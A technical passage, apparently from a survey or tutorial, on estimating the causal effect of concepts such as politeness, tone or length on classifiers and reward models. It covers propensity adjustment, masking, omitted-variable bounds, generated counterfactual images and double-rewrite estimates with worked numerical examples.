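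Gui and Veitch then applied the method to consumer complaints filed with a US financial regulator, to see whether polite complaints were more likely to get a response within 15 days. The unadjusted difference was −0.038, which would mean that politeness slightly hurts. The adjusted estimate was 0.200, with a 95% interval from 0.171 to 0.229. They note that this fits the intuition that politeness helps. The estimate can't be checked against a known true effect, and given the coverage in the simulations, the interval is probably too narrow. The uncorrected outcome model gave a similar 0.195, but this is weak confirmation because the corrected estimate uses the same kind of outcome model.

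Neubrander and colleagues retested the estimator on Amazon reviews of health products, with positive or negative sentiment words as the concept. Only 2–6% of the reviews had estimated propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. The original formula gave unusable results, so they dropped or capped the extreme scores. Under the theorem, the true pair of expected outcomes does not reveal the concept, but a network whose input includes the sentiment words can evidently produce estimates that do.

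They also returned to the complaints data to test whether hedging ("perhaps", "it seems") affects whether responses are timely. Their method gave an effect of −0.006, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.023, and Gui and Veitch's estimator also gave no clear effect. This does not contradict the result for politeness, which is a different concept.

### When the outcome is a classifier's score

Gui and Veitch's outcomes are people's reactions. A clerk could plausibly notice that a complaint is polite and treat all polite complaints alike. A classifier computes its score from the words, and in the waiter example it scores an insult much lower than a long wait. The theorem needs version irrelevance, and its first condition fails here because the words that express only the concept affect the score beyond conveying the concept's value to the reader.

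The waiter example shows the problem. On the review site, 70% of complaints are about a wait (score 0.60), 10% about an insult (0.30) and 20% about distraction (0.75). For a review without a complaint, the natural value of Q(1, X) is the average score of a complaint, 0.60. For a review with a complaint, X includes the complaint's wording, so Q(1, X) is the review's own score. Values of 0.30 and 0.75 therefore occur only in reviews with a complaint. For these 30% of complaints, no complaint-free review has the same pair, even if the rest of the text is identical. Complaints about a wait do have a match, but only because their score happens to equal the average.

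The other number, Q(0, X), is just as problematic. For a review with a complaint, it is the expected score of a text with exactly the same words but no complaint, and no such text can exist. In Gui and Veitch's model the number still makes sense, because the wording of the complaint doesn't matter and the analyst can estimate the number from complaint-free reviews. If the wording does matter, the number is whatever the network extrapolates. An auditor of a frozen classifier therefore knows one number in each pair exactly, because it is the classifier's score, but has no direct data on the other. Gui and Veitch recommend a more accurate outcome model to improve coverage, but here it would mostly improve the estimate of the number the auditor already knows.

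Their simulation could not reveal this problem because it computed the outcome from the star rating and the product type, so any two five-star reviews of CDs had the same expected outcome however they were worded. Neubrander and colleagues' simulated outcomes have the same property.

If an auditor tries to solve the problem by also holding the wording of the complaint fixed, the second condition fails instead, because the wording reveals that there is a complaint. The second condition fails automatically if customers of expensive restaurants complain more mildly. The wording then depends on both the service and the price, which makes it part of X_CZ, and the theorem requires that X_CZ not reveal the concept.

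If the auditor can describe the rest of the review separately from the complaint, they can still adjust for that description and get an average effect over wordings, as with VanderWeele and Hernán's surgeons. This effect is −0.20 in the waiter example. But an auditor who can separate the complaint from the rest can usually replace it and run the classifier on the new text, which is more direct. Comparing existing texts is most useful when the auditor has only a log of texts and scores, or when the outcome is a human decision that nobody can rerun.

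### Taking the concept out of the description

Neubrander and colleagues' own remedy is masking. Before computing a description of the text, they delete the words that define the concept or replace them with blanks, so that "I loved this book" and "I hated this book" become identical. They prove that if the masked text contains no information about the concept beyond what the true confounders contain, any description computed from it has at least as much overlap as the confounders do.

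This condition is easiest to meet when a word list defines the concept. If the concept is rudeness itself, deleting "rude" from a review that also quotes the waiter's insult does not remove it. The number of blanks left by masking can also reveal the concept, for example if texts with the concept contain one listed word and the others contain none. Neubrander and colleagues therefore train their language model on masked texts but apply it to the originals.

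A simulation with a true effect of 0.5 represented each text by its mix of topics, using a model that uses only word counts. With the original texts, 99.98% of the propensity scores fell outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. Deleting the defining words reduced this share to 1.7%, and the bias of an estimate that weights texts by their propensity scores fell from 0.090 to 0.009.

They also tried LEACE, a method that erases everything in a description that linearly predicts the concept. It removed nearly all extreme propensity scores, but the bias was 0.110, the same as without any adjustment. As with Gao and Chen's pseudo-concepts, the method removed the information needed to correct the bias.

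In tests with a language model and simulated outcomes for the health reviews, masking reduced the bias from 1.060 to −0.067 in one setting with strong confounding. With a yes-or-no outcome, it reduced the bias only from 0.235 to 0.100. Between 87% and 98% of the propensity scores were in the desired range, but this is partly because the training penalises scores outside it, so the remaining bias is better evidence of how well the method works.

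Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, face the same dilemma with texts they generate themselves. They strengthen a feature inside a language model while it writes, and want to adjust for the other changes this causes in the text. Embeddings of the finished texts predict the strengthened feature almost perfectly, so the team predicts each number in the embedding from the feature and keeps only the part that the feature doesn't predict.

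They bound the resulting error by 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the rest of the text still differs between the two groups after adjustment, and L is how fast the outcome can change with the rest of the text. For the street photographs with no adjustment, the groups differ by 0.6 in how often a road appears and a road adds 0.5 to the score, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The actual error is 0.3. But an auditor who has no labels for the rest of the text cannot calculate δ.

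In Feldman and colleagues' simulations, using the remainders greatly reduced the bias compared with using the full embeddings. But they computed the simulated outcomes from the remainders, so nothing the method removed could be a confounder. The street photographs show what can happen when what is removed can confound. The remainder of the road variable is the same as in Gao and Chen's method, so a linear adjustment for it still gives 0.4. The remainder also has a different value for each of the four kinds of picture (0.2, −0.8, 0.8 and −0.2), so a flexible model could infer from it whether there is a car, and overlap would fail as well.

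### Selecting the words that matter

Another option is to keep only a few words of the text. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, study treatments outside the text, such as giving intravenous fluids to a patient described in a doctor's note. The note does not determine the treatment, so overlap can hold in principle, but notes contain so many irrelevant words that a model fits chance patterns and assigns some patients propensity scores near 0 or 1.

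Their method, CATR, gives each word a weight and is trained to do three things at once:

- predict the treatment and the outcome from the weighted words
- concentrate the weight on few words
- make the errors of the two predictions independent of each other

The third goal is a check. If the selected words contain everything necessary, and the noise in the outcome is independent of the text and the treatment, the two errors are independent. Dependent errors therefore show that something is missing, although independent errors do not prove that the selection is complete.

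Zhang and Cai tested CATR on real intensive-care notes with simulated treatments and outcomes. DragonNet and CausalBERT are neural networks that use the whole note, and DIVA is designed to infer the hidden confounders. The bias and coverage below are for an estimator that combines an outcome model with propensity scores, as Gui and Veitch's does.

| Method | Propensity scores outside 0.03–0.97 | Average absolute error | Coverage |
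|---|---|---|---|
| CATR | 10.7% | 0.261 | 90.0% |
| DragonNet | 28.9% | 0.320 | 85.0% |
| CausalBERT | 31.0% | 0.351 | 87.5% |
| DIVA | 1.5% | 0.470 | 72.0% |

DIVA had by far the fewest extreme propensity scores but the largest error. Good overlap alone therefore doesn't show that an estimate is good, because a description that leaves out the confounders can have excellent overlap.

In the main test, a few words such as "sepsis" and "shock" determined the confounding, which suits a method that selects words. Zhang and Cai also ran a test in which the confounding was spread over the whole note. In that test, the same network without selection did better, with an error of 0.134 against 0.288 for estimates that relied on propensity scores alone.

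CATR would not work unchanged for a concept inside the text. Because it learns to predict the treatment, it would tend to select the words that express the concept. The independence check would not detect this, because if the selected words determine the concept, the prediction error is always zero, and a constant is independent of everything. An auditor would have to mask the concept before selecting words.

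### Fidelity against overlap

All of these methods require a choice about how much of the text to keep. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, measure the consequences of that choice. They define the isolated effect of a concept as its average effect when the rest of the text follows the same distribution whether or not the concept is present. If that distribution comes from the whole collection, the isolated effect corresponds to the adjusted average. If it comes only from texts with the concept, the estimate needs less overlap, because each text with the concept needs a comparable text without it, but texts without the concept don't all need a comparable text with it. The natural effect is the plain difference, in which the rest of the text varies with the concept as it usually does.

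Lin and colleagues assume that the concept's value and the rest of the text together determine the expected outcome, so their method has the same difficulty with wording as Gui and Veitch's. They also think overlap is a reasonable assumption, since any description of the rest of the text is incomplete. That seems too optimistic, because incomplete descriptions predicted the concept almost perfectly in Neubrander and colleagues' results. However, Lin and colleagues' own measures can help an analyst notice the problem.

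The first measure, fidelity, is the average squared error when a model predicts the outcome from the concept and the description:

σ² = E( (Y − predicted Y)² )

The second, overlap, is the average squared weight that the estimate gives to a text:

ν² = E( weight² )

For the average effect over the whole collection, the weight is 1 divided by the probability of the text's actual concept value, given its description. The weight is negative for texts without the concept, but squaring removes the sign. Lower values are better for both measures, despite their names. The lowest value of ν² is 4, when every propensity score is 0.5. If every score is 0.1 or 0.9, ν² is about 11.1, and if every score is 0.01 or 0.99, it is about 101.

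A richer description usually improves fidelity and worsens overlap. Both enter the bound on omitted-variable bias, the error due to whatever the description leaves out:

|error| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D

The analyst has to supply the last two numbers. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the omitted properties would explain. C_D² is the proportion by which including them would increase ν².

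Suppose that the estimate is 0.3, the fidelity measure σ² is 0.25, the overlap measure ν² is 4, and both sensitivity parameters are 0.5. Then

|error| ≤ √0.25 × √4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

and the effect lies between 0.05 and 0.55. If a richer description worsened ν² to 11.1 without improving fidelity, the range would widen to about −0.12 to 0.72, and the sign would no longer be certain. If it also improved σ² to 0.09, the range would be back to 0.05 to 0.55. (This assumes that the estimate and the sensitivity parameters stay the same.)

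The robustness value summarises this in one number:

RV = |estimate| / (σν)

It is the product of C_Y and C_D at which the range reaches zero. Here it is 0.3, slightly above the assumed product of 0.25.

We can check the bound on the street photographs, where the error is known. Without adjustment, the estimate is 0.4, σ² is 0.04 and ν² is 4. The road explains all the remaining variation in the score, so C_Y is 1. Including it would raise ν² from 4 to 6.25, an increase of 56.25%, so C_D is 0.75. The bound is therefore 0.2 × 2 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.3, which equals the actual error. This gives a range of 0.1 to 0.7, and the true effect is 0.1.

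Lin and colleagues tested their approach on Amazon reviews, with simulated "helpful" votes that depended on ten categories of words. They estimated the effect of one category at a time while adjusting for two to nine of the others. As they added categories, the estimates generally moved closer to the true effect, fidelity improved and overlap worsened. The robustness value usually rose, so the gain in fidelity outweighed the loss of overlap. But when the votes depended on the categories in a more complicated way, the robustness value for internet slang fell sharply after the sixth category, and the estimate began to move away from the true effect.

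Lin and colleagues' second test used Reddit posts by people who had taken one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their body weight. The reference effect came from a clinical trial of patients with type 2 diabetes, so it need not hold exactly for Reddit users. They compared descriptions of the posts ranging from simple word categories to large embeddings. The MPNet embedding had much worse overlap than the rest. Compressing it to 200 numbers improved its overlap and moved its estimate into the trial's confidence interval.

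The estimate closest to the trial came from SenteCon-Empath, a set of word categories scored with the help of a language model. To find realistic values for C_Y and C_D, Lin and colleagues removed relevant categories such as "exercise" and recalculated both models. They also masked the drug names, body weights and words like "loss" in the posts. Omissions of that size left the lower end of the range above zero, but the ordinary 95% confidence interval for every description included zero. The robustness value concerns only omitted properties, so an estimate can be robust by this measure and still too noisy to show the direction of the effect.

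One of the two sensitivity parameters, C_Y, is easier to bound for a classifier. When people supply the outcomes, some of the remaining variation comes from differences between readers, which no property of the text would explain. A frozen classifier always gives the same text the same score, so all of the remaining variation comes from the text. Some of it may come from the wording of the concept, so C_Y = 1 is the worst case. In the numerical example, this would widen the range to −0.2 to 0.8.

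C_D has no such upper limit. If the omitted properties include the wording of the complaint, they determine the concept, so the weights become infinite and the bound is useless. The auditor has to decide which omitted properties belong to the rest of the text. The auditor can then, as Lin and colleagues did, leave out a labelled property that clearly matters, such as the price of the restaurant, and ask whether any unlabelled property is likely to matter more.

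## Rewrites and generated images that change more than the concept

Adjustment can use only the inputs that a collection contains. An image generator or a language model can produce the missing version of an input, such as the same review with a complaint added. If we can assume that the generator changes only the concept, the collection doesn't need overlap, and the auditor doesn't need a list of everything that accompanies the concept.

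Let I be an input without the concept, I* its perfect counterpart with the concept, and I′ the version that the generator actually produces. Then

f(I′) − f(I) = { f(I*) − f(I) } + { f(I′) − f(I*) }

The bracket with I* and I is the effect of the concept on this input. The other bracket is the classifier's response to off-target changes, which are changes the generator should not have made. The auditor can calculate the left-hand side exactly, but has no I* and so cannot tell how much of it is effect and how much is error. Generating more inputs helps only if the errors average out to zero.

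### Two estimates from one image generator

Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, an early kind of image generator that is weak by current standards. Its decoder, which rebuilds a picture from its short code, also receives a concept label and a class label, the class being what the classifier should recognise. They trained this generator on the classifier's own training images and used it to estimate the CaCE in two ways:

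- Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder. The analyst draws a random code and decodes it twice, with the concept label set to 1 and to 0 and the class label unchanged. The estimate is the average difference in the classifier's output between the two generated pictures.
- EncDec-CaCE starts from a real picture. The analyst encodes it, flips the concept label, decodes the result, and compares the output for the original with the output for the generated picture.

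EncDec-CaCE can give an effect for particular pictures, such as those that the classifier gets wrong, which Dec-CaCE cannot.

Goyal and colleagues first tested both on images they had constructed, so they knew the true effects. In one set, each picture contains a single bar, the classifier decides whether the bar is horizontal or vertical, and the concept is the bar's colour. In another, the classifier distinguishes photographs of bathrooms from photographs of showers, and the concept is an object that a program pastes into the scene at a fixed size and position. The table shows how often the concept (red, or the pasted object) appears in each class.

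| Images | Frequency in the two classes | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 98%, 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Bars | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Pasted object | 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Pasted object | 95%, 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
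| Pasted object | 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Pasted object | 99%, 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

Dec-CaCE is never off by much more than 0.06. EncDec-CaCE is only about half the true effect when the correlation is strong, and in one case it captures almost none of it. Goyal and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it may arise because the code for a real picture retains traces of the original colour, so flipping the label only partly recolours the bar.

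In a test on coloured handwritten digits, each digit had a typical colour, and the colours varied by a different amount in each of seven versions of the data. The true effect of colour on the digit classifier ranged from 0.058 to 0.094 across these versions. Dec-CaCE was within 0.003 of the true effect and EncDec-CaCE within 0.005, while the plain difference overestimated it by about 0.06 to 0.07.

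The last test used the CelebA photographs, with a classifier that tells women from men and blonde hair as the concept. The true effect is unknown, so Goyal and colleagues took their reference values from StarGAN, another generator that changes hair colour realistically. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blonde, the reference was 0.523, EncDec-CaCE 0.513, Dec-CaCE 0.585 and the plain difference 0.752. EncDec-CaCE was within about 0.01 of the reference in all five settings. But the reference, like EncDec-CaCE, compares real photographs with generated ones, so the two may share some errors, and the tests with bars and pasted objects are better evidence about which estimate to trust.

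### Why a generator can reproduce the correlation

Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator trained on pictures in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together may add cars when the analyst asks only for bicycles. This can happen because the decoder is trained to produce pictures that resemble the training pictures with the same labels. In the invented street photographs, 80% of the pictures with a car contain a road, compared with 20% of those without one. If the roads are unlabelled and the decoder matches the training pictures perfectly, it produces a road for 80% of random codes when the label is "car" and for 20% when it is "no car". Dec-CaCE is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the same as the plain difference, although the true effect is 0.1. Every generated picture could look completely realistic, and a better fit to the training data would not reduce the error.

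The same reasoning helps explain why Dec-CaCE did so well in the controlled tests. The colour of a bar was correlated only with its orientation, which was also the class label that the decoder received, and the pasted object was correlated only with the type of room. Once the class label was fixed, no other property was correlated with the concept. These tests therefore show that a generator can adjust for a labelled property, but not that it can remove confounding by an unlabelled one. Goyal and colleagues expect their method to reduce confounding without removing it, and they propose diagnostic tests for the generator.

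### Off-target changes by newer image editors

Most newer image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an off-target change that arises in these models even if the training data contain no misleading correlation. To make a requested change clearly visible, users raise a guidance weight, which strengthens the influence of the labels on the picture. The standard method applies one weight to all labels, so a request for a smile also strengthens the influence of the labels for age and sex, which should have stayed as they were. In one of the paper's examples, stronger guidance towards a smile made the person look older and added glasses.

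To measure such changes, Xia and colleagues had a separate classifier detect each attribute in the edited images, and recorded how much its detection score (the area under the ROC curve) rose compared with no extra guidance. When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, standard guidance raised the score by 10.7 points for an attribute that should not have changed. Their remedy, which uses one guidance weight for the labels that should change and another for those that should not, reduced this rise to 0.6 points, while the score for sex itself rose by 7.6. An auditor who used the standard method could mistake a classifier's reaction to exaggerated signs of race or disease for an effect of sex. The remedy works only for properties with labels, and it does not show what the editor changes before anyone raises the weight.

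Image editors that follow written instructions also change things outside the area they should edit. In *Edit Spillover as a Probe*, Li and Chu (2026) gave five of these editors 200 images, each with a marked box containing text to replace. Between 3.49% and 11.46% of the pixels outside the box changed noticeably, depending on the editor. One editor, told to change a shop sign from "Old Wang Noodle House" to "Xinhua Bookstore", also changed "Old Wang" to "Xinhua" on a distant menu.

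Li and Chu take such changes as evidence that the models understand how things in a scene belong together. The menu is better evidence for this than their statistics. They count 40–58% of the altered areas as related in meaning to the edit, but they set the threshold for "related" near the median similarity, so a share of about half is unsurprising. The new menu is an off-target change if the intervention is to edit the sign alone, but not if it is to rerun the scene with the shop having had a different name from the start.

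### Rewriting a text twice

Language models also tend to change more than they are asked to when they edit text. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. Even when asked to make minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. The students' own revisions, based on the same expert feedback, typically changed the frequency of each word class by less than 5%. A classifier that responds to adjectives could therefore appear to respond to almost any concept that a language model edits.

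The models also shifted the essays in a common direction, and because this error is predictable, an analyst may be able to cancel it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) do this for reward models in *RATE*. A reward model scores responses to prompts, and developers use the scores to train language models to give better responses. Like a classifier, it takes in a text and outputs a number, so the method applies directly to classifiers too.

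For a concept such as positive tone, RATE works as follows:

1. Take a negative text and tell a language model to make it positive and change nothing else.
2. Tell the model to make the result negative again, with the same restriction.
3. Subtract the score of the second rewrite from the score of the first. The original's score plays no part.

RATE compares two rewrites, so if the model corrects typos whenever it rewrites, neither text has any and the correction cannot affect the difference. If an original were compared with its rewrite instead, only the original could have typos. Dec-CaCE also compares two generated inputs, whereas EncDec-CaCE compares an original with a generated input.

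Let R(y) be the score of text y, and let Re(y, c) be a rewrite of y in which the concept has value c. RATE gives three estimates:

effect on texts without the concept = average of { R( Re(y, 1) ) − R( Re(Re(y, 1), 0) ) }

effect on texts with the concept = average of { R( Re(Re(y, 0), 1) ) − R( Re(y, 0) ) }

effect on all texts = the two averages, weighted by the share of each kind of text

Statisticians call these the effects on the untreated, on the treated and on everyone. They can differ, for example if losing helpfulness lowers a reward model's score more than gaining it raises the score. The effect on everyone corresponds to the CaCE.

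### A worked example: tone and typos

Suppose a negative text with typos scores 2.0, its positive rewrite scores 3.5, and the rewrite back to negative scores 2.5. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of tone is 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5, and the double-rewrite estimate is 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.0. The single-rewrite estimate is 0.5 higher because it wrongly includes the effect of the language model correcting the typos.

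Now add a positive text that never had typos, and suppose that each kind makes up half of the collection.

| Original text | Original's score | First rewrite | Rewrite back | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, with typos | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Positive, no typos | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The plain difference between the originals is 1.5, which is 0.5 too high. The single-rewrite estimates average 1.25, so they remove only half of this error.

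If the positive text had typos too, its original would score 3.0 and its single-rewrite estimate would be 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5. The overall average would then be 1.0, which is correct, but only because the errors for positive and negative texts cancel. An auditor who reported the two effects separately would get both wrong.

### The two assumptions and the theorem

To prove that the double rewrite works, Reber and colleagues divide a text's properties into three groups. C is the concept, Z contains the other properties that rewriting never changes, such as topic and language, and V contains those that it may change, such as spelling and formatting. Leaving out the prompt for brevity, the two assumptions are:

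1. Every rewrite replaces V with a random draw from the same distribution, whichever way the model is changing the concept.
2. The score is a sum, A(C, Z) + B(V), so the properties in V add or subtract the same amount whatever the concept and the topic.

For a negative text with Z = z and V = v, the proof runs as follows:

1. The positive rewrite scores A(1, z) + B(V′), where V′ is its draw of the changeable properties.
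2. The rewrite back scores A(0, z) + B(V″), with a new draw V″.
3. Because V′ and V″ come from the same distribution, B(V′) and B(V″) have the same average. The average difference between the two scores is therefore A(1, z) − A(0, z).
4. A perfect counterpart of the original would have kept V = v. The true effect is A(1, z) + B(v) − A(0, z) − B(v), which is the same number.

The argument for positive texts is the same with the concept's two values swapped. The theorem also requires bounded scores and texts drawn independently from a population containing both values of the concept. All three estimates are then unbiased, and their typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of texts. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, meant to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer.

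Only the last step of the proof needs the second assumption. If that assumption fails, the double rewrite still estimates the average effect of the concept, but in texts with the language model's spelling and style, so the estimate is the CaCE of a different generating process. For example, a classifier that reacts to tone only in well-spelled texts would show an effect in the rewrites but not in the badly spelled originals.

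A failure of the first assumption is more serious. Suppose that positive rewrites in the example are also longer, which adds 0.3 to the score, and that negative rewrites have no extra length. The positive rewrite now scores 3.8 and the rewrite back still scores 2.5, so the double-rewrite estimate is 1.3 instead of 1.0. Rewriting twice cannot remove this error, because the extra length is present only when the tone is positive.

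Reber and colleagues look for off-target changes by comparing the scores of the original texts with the scores of the same texts after two rewrites. If rewriting changed only the concept, the two sets of scores would have the same distribution. In a collection of chatbot conversations, the distributions differed. In the example, the check detects the removal of the typos as a shift of 0.5 in the negative text's score. But the shift is 0.5 with or without the extra length, so the check misses the error that matters for RATE. Counting the words in positive and negative rewrites would reveal the extra length, but an auditor would have to think of checking for it.

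### Tests of the double rewrite

Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o for all the rewrites. In their first test, the concept was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. In one published example, such a review scored −7.6. Its rewrite to start with a consonant scored −5.6, and so did the rewrite back to a vowel, so the single-rewrite estimate is −2.0 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0. As they misspelled more of the words, the plain difference and the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

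This test suits the method because GPT-4o has no obvious reason to correct more typos in one direction than in the other. The next test measured the effect of a review's length on a sentiment classifier instead of a reward model. Length should hardly affect this classifier. From about 9,000 film reviews, the team built eleven collections in which the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to 0% among negative ones. The plain difference was highly sensitive to this correlation. Both rewrite estimates stayed near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate became steadily more negative as the correlation grew. This could happen if GPT-4o's rewrites express the original sentiment more clearly, since rewriting would then raise the scores of long positive reviews and lower those of short negative ones.

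A third test varied how strongly helpfulness was correlated with complexity in 5,148 responses from the HelpSteer collection. The plain difference grew with the correlation, whereas both rewrite estimates were nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate varied less. But nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on this reward model, and an estimate with a constant bias would look just as stable.

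On unaltered data, the plain difference was much larger than RATE's estimate for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of plain comparisons. They also report scores for eight randomly chosen answers to Reddit questions, with length as the concept. The single-rewrite estimates are all positive and average 0.019. The double-rewrite estimates average 0.002, and three are negative. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect, but they show how much of the apparent benefit of length can come from the rewriting itself.

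The first assumption may also fail for length. GPT-4o has to drop some content when it shortens an answer. When it lengthens the result again, it no longer has that content and may add padding instead. RATE then measures the effect of the kind of length that GPT-4o adds. People may write longer answers because they have more to say, and a reward model could reward that kind of length more.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to compare models with people. They tested four reward models and three language-model judges on five response features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions, exaggerated the feature in an answer, and then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%.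 Across all features, the models disagreed with the majority of three human annotators 39.4% of the time. The language-model judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

These figures count how often one version wins, but RATE's theorem covers only average differences. Suppose a feature always adds 0.1 to the score, and rewriting errors add or subtract 0.3 with equal probability. The average difference is still 0.1, but the version with the feature wins only half of the comparisons instead of all of them. Random errors can hide a consistent preference, so an auditor who uses double rewrites should also report the average difference.

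### Do rewriting errors depend on the direction?

There is some evidence that language models are better at adding a feature to a text than at removing one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had language models rate rewrites from 1 to 10. Direct rewrites averaged 9.38 when they added a feature and 7.97 when they removed one, and a second judge gave 9.44 and 8.43. If removal often leaves part of the feature in place, the two rewrites that RATE compares differ by less than the whole concept, and its estimate is too small. A more elaborate procedure narrowed the gap to 9.60 against 9.32. These ratings measure the quality of the rewrites, not how much the errors would bias a reward model's scores.

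Errors can also build up from one rewrite to the next. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 language models pairs of instructions that should cancel out, such as splitting a set of accounts by category and merging it again. After one round trip, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8 out of 100 for recovering the original. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3, and GPT-4o, which RATE used for its rewrites, scored 45.6. After ten round trips, the scores were 80.9, 71.5 and 14.7. These documents were thousands of words long and the edits were complex, so changing the tone of a film review should go much better. RATE doesn't need the second rewrite to restore the original, but it does need both rewrites to contain the same off-target changes on average. They won't if the second rewrite loses more content.

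Sometimes a rewrite fails. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, a 2026 study of rewriting in several languages, models occasionally returned the text unchanged, and often switched to English when the text should have been in Arabic or Swahili, although Reber and colleagues expect rewriting to preserve language. An unchanged text contributes a difference of zero, which moves the estimated effect towards zero. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models to ignore superficial features, assigns a response a sensitivity of zero if it has no valid rewritten version. An auditor who did the same would count failed rewrites as evidence of no effect. It is better to exclude the failures, report how many there were, and restrict the conclusion to texts that the model could rewrite.

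The concept may also not apply to a given text. When GPT-4o was told to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it eventually produced a question about making them "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues therefore read samples of the rewrites and use only collections in which the concept is well defined for every text. Reading samples is also the main way to check that the concept has changed, because there is no formal standard for a good rewrite.

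If positive and negative rewrites still differ in something besides the concept, an auditor can try to adjust for the difference, as Feldman and colleagues do with their generated texts, but this brings back the problem of overlap. For a single measurable property such as length, the auditor can instead ask for rewrites of equal length and check that the estimate no longer depends on length.

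## Counterfactual inputs unlike any the classifier has seen

Even a generator that changes only the concept can produce an input that no natural process would. If it adds a car to a photograph of the open sea, the sea stays unchanged, but the classifier has probably never scored such a picture. It will still give a score, because it can run on any grid of pixels. How useful that score is depends partly on why the combination was missing from the data.

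Some combinations of features are impossible. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions people who finished high school before they were born. An analyst can create such records by shuffling one column of a table, but collecting more data will never turn up a real one. Statisticians call this a structural failure of overlap. Other combinations are possible but missing from the data. A collection of city photographs, for example, may contain no car on a beach. This is an empirical failure, and photographs from elsewhere would repair it. If the auditor can't get those photographs, a generator can draw the car on the beach, but the image may have shadows or edges that no camera would record, which would make the input unnatural even though the combination is natural.

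These cases all differ from the apparent overlap violations that Gui and Veitch describe. In those, the full text reveals the concept, but a suitable description of everything else in the text does not.

### When cars and roads always appear together

Suppose that in the street photographs C and Z are always equal. Half of the pictures contain both a car and a road and score 0.8, and the other half contain neither and score 0.2. Let a be the score of a picture with a car but no road, and b the score of a picture with a road but no car. Setting C leaves roads in half of the pictures, so

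E( f(I) | do(C = 1) ) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × a

E( f(I) | do(C = 0) ) = 0.5 × b + 0.5 × 0.2

CaCE = 0.3 + 0.5 × (a − b)

The data contain no information about a or b, except that scores lie between 0 and 1. The effect can therefore be anywhere from −0.2 (when a = 0 and b = 1) to 0.8 (when a = 1 and b = 0). More photographs from the same source would not narrow this range. Its width equals the share of pictures at levels of Z where one value of C is missing. Here that is all of them, so the width is 1. If it were a tenth of them, the width would be 0.1.

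An auditor who can run the classifier could generate the two missing kinds of picture and score them. With the original formula, 0.2 + 0.1C + 0.5Z, the scores are a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, and the effect is 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.7) = 0.1.

This describes how the classifier scores those generated pictures, but it may not reflect anything the classifier learned from data. If cars and roads also always appeared together in training, the formula 0.2 + 0.6C, which has an effect of 0.6, would have fitted the training pictures equally well. Which formula a network ends up with then depends on its architecture, its random starting weights and other details of training. Retraining it from different starting weights could change the effect from 0.1 to 0.6 without changing the score of any natural picture.

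The auditor's collection may also differ from the training data. If the classifier was trained on many pictures of cars without roads, pictures like the generated ones are missing only from the auditor's collection.

### The case against off-manifold inputs

The data manifold is the set of inputs that the natural process could produce, and inputs outside it are off-manifold. Most of the dispute about off-manifold inputs concerns tabular data, where each feature has its own column.

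A common way to measure a feature's importance is to shuffle its column and see how much worse the predictions get. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) object that if two features are strongly correlated, shuffling one creates many rows unlike any in the training data. They simulated an outcome that is a weighted sum of ten features, with a correlation of 0.9 between the first two. These two and three others each had a weight of 1. But with neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees), shuffling ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. With linear regression, shuffling ranked them correctly, because linear regression extrapolates using the right formula.

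A smaller simulation shows what goes wrong in the forests. The outcome depended on only one of two correlated features. The forests' predictions hardly varied with the irrelevant feature where there were data, but they varied with both features in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the same box as the new row, and a box that covers an empty corner may extend to the data along either axis. Neural networks trained on such data failed differently, in that their predictions differed more from one another the further the inputs were from the training data.

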